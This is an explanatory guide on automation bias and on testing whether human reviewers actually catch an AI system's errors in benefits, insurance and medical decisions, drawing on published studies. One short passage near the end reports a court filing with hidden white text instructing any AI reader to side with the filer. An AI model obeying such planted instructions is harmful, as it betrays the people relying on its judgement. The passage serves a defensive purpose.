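4. Multiply the starting odds by the resulting ratios.
5. Halve every ratio, then double every ratio, and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose a flagged claimant says he isn't working. A neighbour phones and says he is decorating houses, then sends a photograph of a van outside his home. Separately, the investigator finds a public post in which he offers to paint kitchens. The investigator groups the call and the photograph as one piece of evidence, because both come from one person who may have a grudge. She guesses that such a report would turn up for 8 in 100 cheating claimants and 2 in 100 honest ones, a ratio of 4. She guesses a lower ratio, 2, for the post, because he may only be looking for work.

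Starting from 27%, these ratios give a probability of 75%. Halving both ratios lowers it to 42%, and doubling both raises it to 92%. The exact figure is worth little, but even 42% is high enough to justify asking him for his bank statements. The range is far too wide to justify stopping his payments.

If she reports the result in words, the office should define those words. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues used a scale on which "unlikely" meant 30% to 50%, "possible" 50% to 70%, "likely" 70% to 90% and "highly likely" 90% or more. Many people would call a 10% chance "possible", so a scale like this helps only if everyone who reads the report can see it.

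When she and the AI disagree, she shouldn't side with whichever is more confident. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. The players on each team gave their own answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then chose a final answer. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

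The tournaments also show why the second step matters. When one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, teams failed to take up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. They seem to have counted the agreement as confirmation, although an AI can easily share a person's mistake. The trivia questions were written to be hard for both people and AI, so the percentage won't apply to office work, but office workers will probably also be tempted to treat an AI's agreement as confirmation.

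### When one fact should override the score

A fact is strong enough to outweigh all other evidence if it would almost never turn up unless one particular conclusion were true. Whether a document meets that standard depends on how easily someone could have produced it even if the conclusion were false.

The claimant whose balance rose by £4,000 says her brother was repaying a loan. Suppose 60% of honest claimants in her position could produce a letter from the relative, and 20% of dishonest ones could persuade a relative to write a false one. The letter is then three times as likely to come from an honest claimant, and it lowers the chance of fraud from 27% to 11%, which is helpful but not decisive. Now suppose she also has a bank statement from the year before, showing £4,000 going from her account to his. Perhaps only 1% of dishonest claimants could show that. Because the statement and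 the letter are evidence of the same loan, the investigator should use the statement in place of the letter. It lowers the chance of fraud from 27% to 0.6%, so the investigator can clear this payment whatever the system's score.

If a well-calibrated system had given a 99% probability of fraud, though, the same statement would lower it only to 62%. Clearing her would take stronger evidence, such as proof that the score was based on the records of another person with the same name.

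A fact can also be decisive because it bears on a question that the AI's confidence score doesn't cover. Suppose an AI is 95% confident that a patient has a bacterial infection and recommends penicillin, but the patient has a confirmed severe allergy to it. The 95% may be accurate, but it applies only to the diagnosis, and no level of confidence in the diagnosis makes penicillin safe for this patient. Likewise, a claimant whose savings are over the legal limit isn't entitled to the benefit, even if the system is right that she is honest.

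A reviewer can mistake almost any striking detail for a decisive one, as the bail judges did when they detained more people after hearing about an unrelated violent crime. Before overriding a score because of such a detail, she should confirm it with whoever holds the original record and check whether the system already had it. She should also ask whether she would have given as much weight to a fact of the same quality that pointed the other way.

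A decisive fact can also count against a claimant, even if the system didn't flag the claim. If an employer confirms that someone who reported no income has worked full-time for six months, and the dates and identity match, the investigator should open a case and ask the claimant about it.

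## Keeping reviewers from deferring to the machine

Automation bias has several causes, and some would sway even a careful and sensible person. For example, an investigator can confirm an AI system's flag in seconds, while weighing the evidence may take her half an hour.

### Why people defer

Reviewers who check an accurate system rarely find errors. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and a proper check takes ten minutes. Even a reviewer who catches every error will spend, on average, 200 minutes checking for each one she finds. If the system improves to 99%, she will spend 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. The more accurate the system is, the more her experience will lead her to see checking as a waste of time. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises earlier reviews which found that people often stop examining a system's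 answers critically once they see it as highly reliable. Heavy workloads, time pressure and answers that are hard to verify add to the problem.

Disagreeing also tends to take more explaining than agreeing. A reviewer who overrides a flag may have to write a justification or persuade a supervisor, while one who accepts it moves on to the next file. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring correct advice. But someone who made the same mistake as an approved system can cite the system in their defence, which may be why some Canadian judges and lawyers liked risk scores they didn't believe in.

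The first answer a reviewer sees also shapes what she looks for. If the system suggests undeclared wages, she will look for wages, and a regular payment of £180 will seem to fit. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support existing beliefs.

The lack of a flag can have the same effect. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests people search less carefully where the machine has found nothing.

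People defer to other people too. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and the advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. Reminding reviewers that advice comes from a computer is therefore unlikely to keep them from deferring to it.

Over time, a reviewer may also lose the skill she needs to disagree with the AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who searched for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

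### How often wrong advice gets through

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose study Sánchez also reviews, provide the clearest older estimate. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

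| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages can't be applied to routine screening, because the study used no real AI, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect of each wrong suggestion, though, since people who see many errors have more reason to become suspicious.

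Experience protected people more in a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune.

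Training people about AI doesn't fully prevent them from deferring to it either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions had no errors, while the other's contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and that those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

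The trial shows that a course of this kind isn't enough to make wrong advice harmless. Because every participant had taken the course, we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

Both Dratsch's study and Qazi's trial compare wrong advice with right advice, which overstates the harm. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 35 points, but wrong advice lowers her accuracy by only 10, and the other 25 are the improvement she would have had with right advice.

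In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it made the same mistake independently 38.8% of the time. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of deference, though it could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the doctors without AI had no reference sources either, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

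### What each remedy costs

A remedy that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject good advice. The reviewer who judged 200 old benefits claims was at first right on 30 where the system was wrong, and wrong on 40 where it was right. If a remedy raised her resistance rate by 20 points, she would keep six more of her 30 right answers. The remedy would be worth having only if it lowered her adoption rate by less than 15 points, because a 15-point fall would leave six more of her 40 wrong answers uncorrected. With the more accurate system, she was at first right on six claims where the system was wrong, and wrong on 46 where it was right. The same rise in resistance would then preserve only about one more right answer, and a fall in adoption of less than three points would cancel that gain.

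**Confidence signals.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of these signals on 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

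This result is promising, but the light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so it gave the physicians new information about which recommendations were wrong as well as reminding them to be careful. Other models may also spot errors that researchers insert on purpose more easily than a model's natural errors, which they often share. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The 7.6 points are also an average over good and bad recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether the physicians rejected correct advice more often.

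Warnings are easier to add, but the evidence that they work is inconsistent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always on samples with the same mix of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten.

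| Warning | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 29% | – |
| AI can be biased and make errors (first test) | 17% | 30% | – |
| AI can be biased and make errors (second test) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The general warning seemed to work in one experiment and made almost no difference in the next, which used the same message and nearly the same procedure. Stating the error rate seemed to work better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. Printing the error rate is easy, so an office may as well do it, but it shouldn't count on the effect.

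People can also know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to notice them. Participants who received no accuracy figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate. They still followed more of its wrong advice than any other group.

The warnings didn't make people reject correct advice, but this task could hardly have shown such an effect. Nearly everyone classified the other samples correctly with or without a warning, so they needed little help from the AI. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after seeing either its accuracy or its error rate. On a harder task, a warning might therefore lead people to reject some good advice.

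**Explanations.** An explanation should help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer, but it can also make the answer more persuasive, as irrelevant citations seemed to do for physicians. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

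| Format | Radiologists accepted a right diagnosis with a sound explanation | Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis with a flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 87.7% | 80.0% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped radiologists judge when the AI was wrong, but those who saw it accepted wrong diagnoses just as often as those given no explanation. Part of the advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when told to reason step by step, compared with 75% when asked only for a diagnosis and 65% for the first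 diagnosis on its ranked lists. Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy, but not significantly better in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

The ranked list did much worse. Radiologists usually accepted its first diagnosis even when it was wrong, and they were slightly less likely to accept it when it was right. The researchers suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. The wrong answers were on different cases in each format, which may account for some of the difference. The lists that helped people in earlier experiments varied in length with the AI's uncertainty, while these always had five entries.

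*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, suggests how explanations can backfire. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one. But they also trusted the AI more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. There were no comparable effects on whether people followed correct advice. The researchers measured these attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so they can't prove that shifting responsibility to the AI caused people to defer, but it is plausible because people usually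 think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision.

A useful explanation includes something the reviewer can check, unlike "High risk because of income pattern." If the explanation is "The March payslip shows £900 and the form says £400," an investigator can look at both documents and see in a minute whether the system misread either of them.

**Answering before seeing the advice** prevents a reviewer from building her first view around it, but this is also the remedy most likely to reduce acceptance of correct advice. In the small study of confidence described earlier, people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch, whether or not the AI was right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. The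 trial by Everett and colleagues also found no benefit from answering first.

### Targets and nH Predict

None of these remedies will help a reviewer whose employer punishes her for disagreeing. Such punishment is the central complaint about nH Predict, an algorithm that forecasts how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. Insurers used the forecasts in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans.

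STAT investigated the algorithm in a four-part series in 2023. Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* says the reporters used internal sources, confidential company documents and court records. STAT's own account of the series, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, says that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who didn't keep close to the forecasts risked losing their jobs.

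A target for the average leaves some room to disagree about individual patients, but not much. Suppose a manager applies it to an employee with 50 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days. The forecasts add up to 850 days, so a 1% margin lets the employee exceed them by 8.5 days in total. If the forecasts are too short for some patients and too long for others, she can extend some stays and shorten others. If they are too short for most patients, she doesn't have enough extra days to correct them, because a single patient who needs nine more days would put her over the limit.

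Ross and Herman report that two days before a patient named Walter was denied further payment, a naviHealth medical director argued that she had recovered enough to no longer qualify for coverage. The director cited the algorithm's estimate that she would need 16.6 days of care, but that estimate isn't evidence that she had recovered. A doctor's involvement in the decision didn't guarantee an independent judgement of her condition. Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth, declined to answer STAT's questions about the case.

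UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was "merely a guide". Patients' families sued in November 2023, and their complaint, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion to depart from the forecast. A complaint isn't a court's finding, and this one cites STAT's reporting, so the complaint and the reporting aren't fully independent evidence. UnitedHealth has called the lawsuit unjustified, according to *nH Predict*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the program.

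A company can have good reasons to discourage overrides. Most of the bail judges who overruled their algorithm made worse decisions, and an insurer might find the same with its staff. But if the company limits overrides, it has given the algorithm most of the decision and should defend the algorithm's accuracy openly. It can't reasonably describe a forecast as only a guide while threatening employees who depart from it.

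Workload can have the same effect without any target. Suppose the benefits investigator must finish 30 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, and about 22 of the claimants are honest. Confirming a flag takes ten minutes, but clearing a claimant takes 30 because she has to phone an employer and write a justification. Confirming every flag would take 300 minutes, leaving 180. Each clearance takes 20 minutes more than a confirmation, so she can clear only nine people. She has to confirm the flags against the other 13 even if she suspects they are honest and has been trained to avoid automation bias.

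### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to disagree with the machine. An office should set her workload by how long it takes to reach the right result, including phone calls. At the benefits office, that would take about 25 minutes per flagged claim on average, which allows 19 claims a day instead of 30. An AI tool may also lengthen the work. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested, so a manager who cuts the time per case when introducing the software may remove the time needed to check its output.

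A reviewer needs the original records, not just the system's summary, open beside its output, and a way to contact the person concerned. Making records quick to reach probably does more than urging her to be vigilant, because each check then takes less effort. Romeo and Conti conclude from their 35 studies that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them, and they recommend designs that prompt users to verify.

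The reviewer must have equal authority to confirm a flag and to clear someone. If she can confirm a flag alone but needs a supervisor's signature to clear someone, agreeing with the machine becomes the easier choice. The office can require a signature for both decisions or for neither. It can also require a short written reason for every decision, so that disagreeing takes no extra paperwork. Sánchez reports advice from the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation on grounds other than that the AI made it, and should record those grounds.

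Finally, managers must not penalize reviewers for disagreeing with the system. That rules out targets for agreement, bonuses tied to the system's forecasts, and discipline for an override that was reasonable on the evidence but turned out to be wrong. Managers must not set a quota for overrides either. If the system is right 99% of the time and reviewers have to reject 5% of its answers, at least four in five rejections will be mistakes.

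## Testing whether human review works

Override quotas do harm, but managers still need to know whether their reviewers improve decisions. Many will look first at the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, because the software can calculate it automatically.

### Why the override rate misleads

If the insurer's software, which approves or refuses claims for water damage, gets 4% of 10,000 claims wrong, it makes 400 errors. Reviewers who override 1% of the outputs change only 100 of them, so 300 errors, or three quarters, remain even if every override is right. If only 60 of the overrides are right, 340 errors remain and the reviewers add 40 of their own. The insurer then makes 380 wrong decisions, only 20 fewer than it would without reviewers.

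If the insurer knows how often the software is wrong, a low override rate can prove that reviewers miss most errors. A high rate can't prove that they catch them, because reviewers who override exactly 4% of the outputs might be changing 400 correct ones.

Checking whether the overrides were right is more useful. If more than half were right, review is more accurate than the software alone, so the insurer doesn't need to check other cases. It picks 100 overrides at random and asks an independent person to decide each case without telling her which answer came from the software. If 64 of the overrides were right, the share of all overrides that were right is probably between 54% and 73%, so review is making the decisions more accurate.

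She should settle them with evidence from outside the file where she can. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a court case with AI-generated transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's signature. The opposing lawyers got an independent transcript, compared the two, and found 39 discrepancies.

Reviewers' impressions can't replace such a check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

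### Planting known errors

Checking overrides can't show how many errors the reviewers missed. To measure that, the insurer can take old claims with known answers, change the software's output so that it is wrong in a realistic way, and mix these claims into the reviewers' ordinary work. It has to remove them before any letter or payment goes out. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with misleading information as an option.

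If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 57% to 80%. If they caught the same share of 240 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 64% to 75%. An overall rate of 70% can also conceal a much lower rate for one kind of error. For example, reviewers might catch 28 of 30 wrong sums but only 14 of 30 missing documents.

The test should check separately whether reviewers notice missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Each of the seven errors that no system caught was something Litvak had deleted from a paper. A person reading a tidy summary has the same difficulty, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

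The insurer should also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, which Litvak's test didn't measure. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 60 planted errors. With both figures, the insurer can apply the cost rule for choosing which cases to review.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both in people. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors, so a test with only large errors will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. The researchers also had to discard eight of their 34 planted errors, because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error took knowledge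 the video didn't supply. An insurer should have someone check its planted errors before it faults reviewers for missing them.

In that experiment, an expert who disagreed with the AI could leave her own score unchanged. At the insurer, the software's output stands unless the reviewer changes it, so the test has to count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it in the final decision.

Reviewers should check for the planted errors at their normal pace, because a test that gives them an hour per claim won't show what they catch in ten minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer financial drafts with one wrong figure each and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not improve at the same rate when they can check more.

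The planted errors should also enter at the start of the process. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the insurer sends them only low-confidence outputs, they may never see a planted error with high confidence, and the test should show this.

Planted errors can't show how common real errors are, or whether the real ones are harder to spot. They may also make reviewers more alert by making errors more common. But planting 60 errors among 6,000 outputs would raise the share of wrong outputs only from 4% to about 5%, which few people would notice. It is fair to tell staff that such tests take place, as long as they don't know which cases are tests.

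### Deciding a blind sample

In a blind sample, reviewers decide randomly chosen cases without seeing the AI's output. This shows how accurate they are on their own, which a test with planted errors can't show. If each reviewer records her answer, then sees the output and decides again, the same cases also show how the output affects her judgement.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simple way to record the results. Each case gets three digits, for the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's answer and the reviewer's final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a case coded 011, the reviewer was wrong at first, the AI was right, and she switched to its answer. The table applies this coding to an invented sample of 500 of the insurer's claims.

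| Code | What happened | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone right throughout | 380 |
| 110 | Reviewer abandoned a right answer the AI shared | 2 |
| 101 | Reviewer kept her right answer against the AI | 18 |
| 100 | Reviewer gave up her right answer for the AI's wrong one | 12 |
| 011 | Reviewer took the AI's right answer | 45 |
| 010 | Reviewer kept her wrong answer against the AI | 15 |
| 001 | Reviewer corrected an error the AI shared | 3 |
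| 000 | Everyone wrong throughout | 25 |

The two rates defined at the start come straight from these counts:

adoption rate = 011 ÷ (011 + 010) = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

resistance rate = 101 ÷ (101 + 100) = 18 ÷ 30 = 60%

Of the 500 claims, the reviewers alone were right on 412, the software alone on 442, and the reviewers with the software on 446. Review therefore added four correct decisions to the software's total, from 21 right overrides and 17 wrong ones, which could easily be luck. The resistance rate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 42% to 75%, because only 30 claims count towards it. Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios partly for this reason, since they use the whole sample, but the two rates are easier for a manager to understand.

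Unless reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, the insurer can't tell whether they agreed with it from the start or changed their minds after seeing it.

Campagner and colleagues' own results show how much that matters. They analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians by their count, although the samples they describe add up to 314. Three of the four used a simulated AI. In one study, 12 radiologists read knee scans, and their final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures, and their final answers matched 72% of the time. The published odds ratios imply that the radiologists adopted the AI's right answers in only about 14% of the cases where it could have corrected them, while the orthopaedic doctors did so in roughly 80%. The orthopaedic figure is rough because that study had only 84 decisions,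 but the difference between the groups was not visible in their agreement rates. The radiologists mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same answer.

An office should measure these rates on its own staff, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

Reviewing a blind sample takes as much time as doing the work without AI, and somebody still has to establish the right answers. It also doesn't quite reproduce ordinary work, because reviewers know when the AI's answer is missing and may take more care.

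### Following up real outcomes

Planted errors and blind samples both depend on someone's judgment of the right answer, which real outcomes can show to be wrong. The insurer can reopen a random selection of reviewed claims after six months and compare the decisions with the plumber's report and the final repair bill.

If a check of 150 randomly chosen claims finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 2%, by the 3/n rule given earlier. So if the software is wrong 4% of the time, reviewers could be catching every error or missing half of them.

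The cases selected for the test have to include some that no one reviewed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target if staff reviewed just the flagged cases. The number rose to 27 if staff also continued ordinary reviews of other cases, which found kinds of error that the AI couldn't detect.

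Some outcomes are never observed. For example, an employer learns how its hires perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. It can fill part of this gap by interviewing 20 rejected applicants chosen at random. A court can't release dangerous defendants to improve its statistics, so its gap will remain.

Some outcomes take so long to appear that organisations measure a stand-in. Hospitals often judge colonoscopies by the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because doctors who find adenomas more often have fewer patients who later develop cancer. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, this rate was similar with and without AI. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that the examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice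 the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so something else may explain the gap, but a hospital that tracked only the usual rate would have had no reason to investigate.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals are the easiest source of confirmed errors, and they often come with an explanation of what went wrong. When an appeal succeeds, the office should look for the same cause of error in other cases, including those of people who never complained.

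Appeals come from people who know they can appeal and have the time and confidence to do it. The ICO warns that people in precarious financial situations, people with certain disabilities and children may be less able to challenge a decision. If an office wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 appeal in one group but only ten in the other, the first group will appear from its records to suffer four times as many errors. Appeals also miss errors in the applicant's favour, since hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much.

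To estimate its error rate, the office has to check some refusals that nobody challenged. The number of appeals understates the errors because most people don't appeal, as in Michigan, while the success rate of appeals may overstate the error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 12 of 200 unchallenged refusals are wrong, that is 6%, so 5,000 such refusals probably include about 300 errors. An office that had counted only its 50 successful appeals would have missed most of its errors.

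### What to record

The tests need records that most offices don't keep. A decision record should hold:

- the output exactly as the reviewer saw it, the version of the system, and the files the system received;
- who reviewed the case, how long it took, and which original records she opened;
- her own view before she saw the output, at least for cases in the blind sample;
- the final decision, whether it overrode the system, and the reasons either way;
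- the version of the letter or document that went out;
- any later appeal, correction or outcome, and the cause of any error.

Two of the court cases Hopkins describes illustrate the less obvious items. A Florida lawyer said he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and removed them, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid instructions in his filings, in tiny white text, for any AI reading them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide, but a reviewer looking at the page would have seen nothing odd. Keeping the file the system received lets someone find such text later.

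The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a form dated 16 June, shows that an official record can require much less. It asks agencies to set out what a person must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". The form calls for a log of the reviewer and the content reviewed only "if deemed appropriate", and says that an ordinary sign-off is enough for many uses.

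The form does establish who is responsible, and its worked example is a low-risk internal task, for which a long record would waste time. For higher-risk uses it requires more detail on risks and safeguards, but it doesn't specify what to record about each decision. It has no place for the reviewer's earlier view, overrides and their reasons, tests with known errors, or outcomes, so an agency could complete it correctly for years and still be unable to calculate any of the rates above. Under the ICO's guidance, by contrast, organisations should log overrides with reasons, set sample sizes and error tolerances in advance, and report test results to senior management.

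### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who catches errors this year may catch fewer after two years of working with AI. The main evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI and used it on some days but not others. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction (795 examinations) and 22.4% afterwards (648 examinations). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

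The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall in detection. The clinics' workload also rose from 795 examinations to 1,382 in about the same length of time, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The rise came mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

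Whatever the cause, the figures show why an office should take its first blind sample before it introduces AI. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, so it seemed to add almost three percentage points. But the rate with AI was about three points lower than the 28.4% from before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

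Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill in medicine. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no evidence of it either. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period with AI and 27.2% afterwards, while the rate for inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

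The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help an office that plans to use its system every day. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers maintaining competence as well as initial training. An office can repeat its blind sample every six months with cases of similar difficulty. A drop in performance matters most if reviewers have to take over when the system fails, or if they need the same skill to notice its mistakes.

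### Acting on the results

The office should decide before testing what results would make it change something, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away bad ones.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| One reviewer misses far more planted errors than colleagues with similar cases and time | Retrain her, and have someone check her recent decisions |
| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error, or catch it only when they have more time | Redesign the work: the time allowed, the records on screen, or which cases reach a person |
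| Errors after review exceed the agreed tolerance, or one fault affects many cases | Suspend the system, decide cases by hand, and correct past decisions |
| Overrides are wrong at least as often as right over a large sample, and better training and design don't help | Remove the review step for that kind of case |

Results in the first row can mislead when they are based on only a few errors. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run will catch five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. In a team of 20 such reviewers, about three will score that low by chance, so the office should test them again before it retrains anyone.

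Suspending the system should need less proof, because the harm grows with every case. An office can suspend it only if it has kept enough people who can do the work by hand. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and how long it will last while developers fix the fault.

A review step that adds as many errors as it fixes costs money and gives false reassurance. Before removing it, the office has to confirm that the law doesn't require a person to review the decisions and that nobody would lose a hearing they are owed. If either condition fails, the office has to repair the review instead. After removing the step, it should keep checking a random sample of the system's decisions, since a new version of the software or a new kind of claim could make human review useful again.
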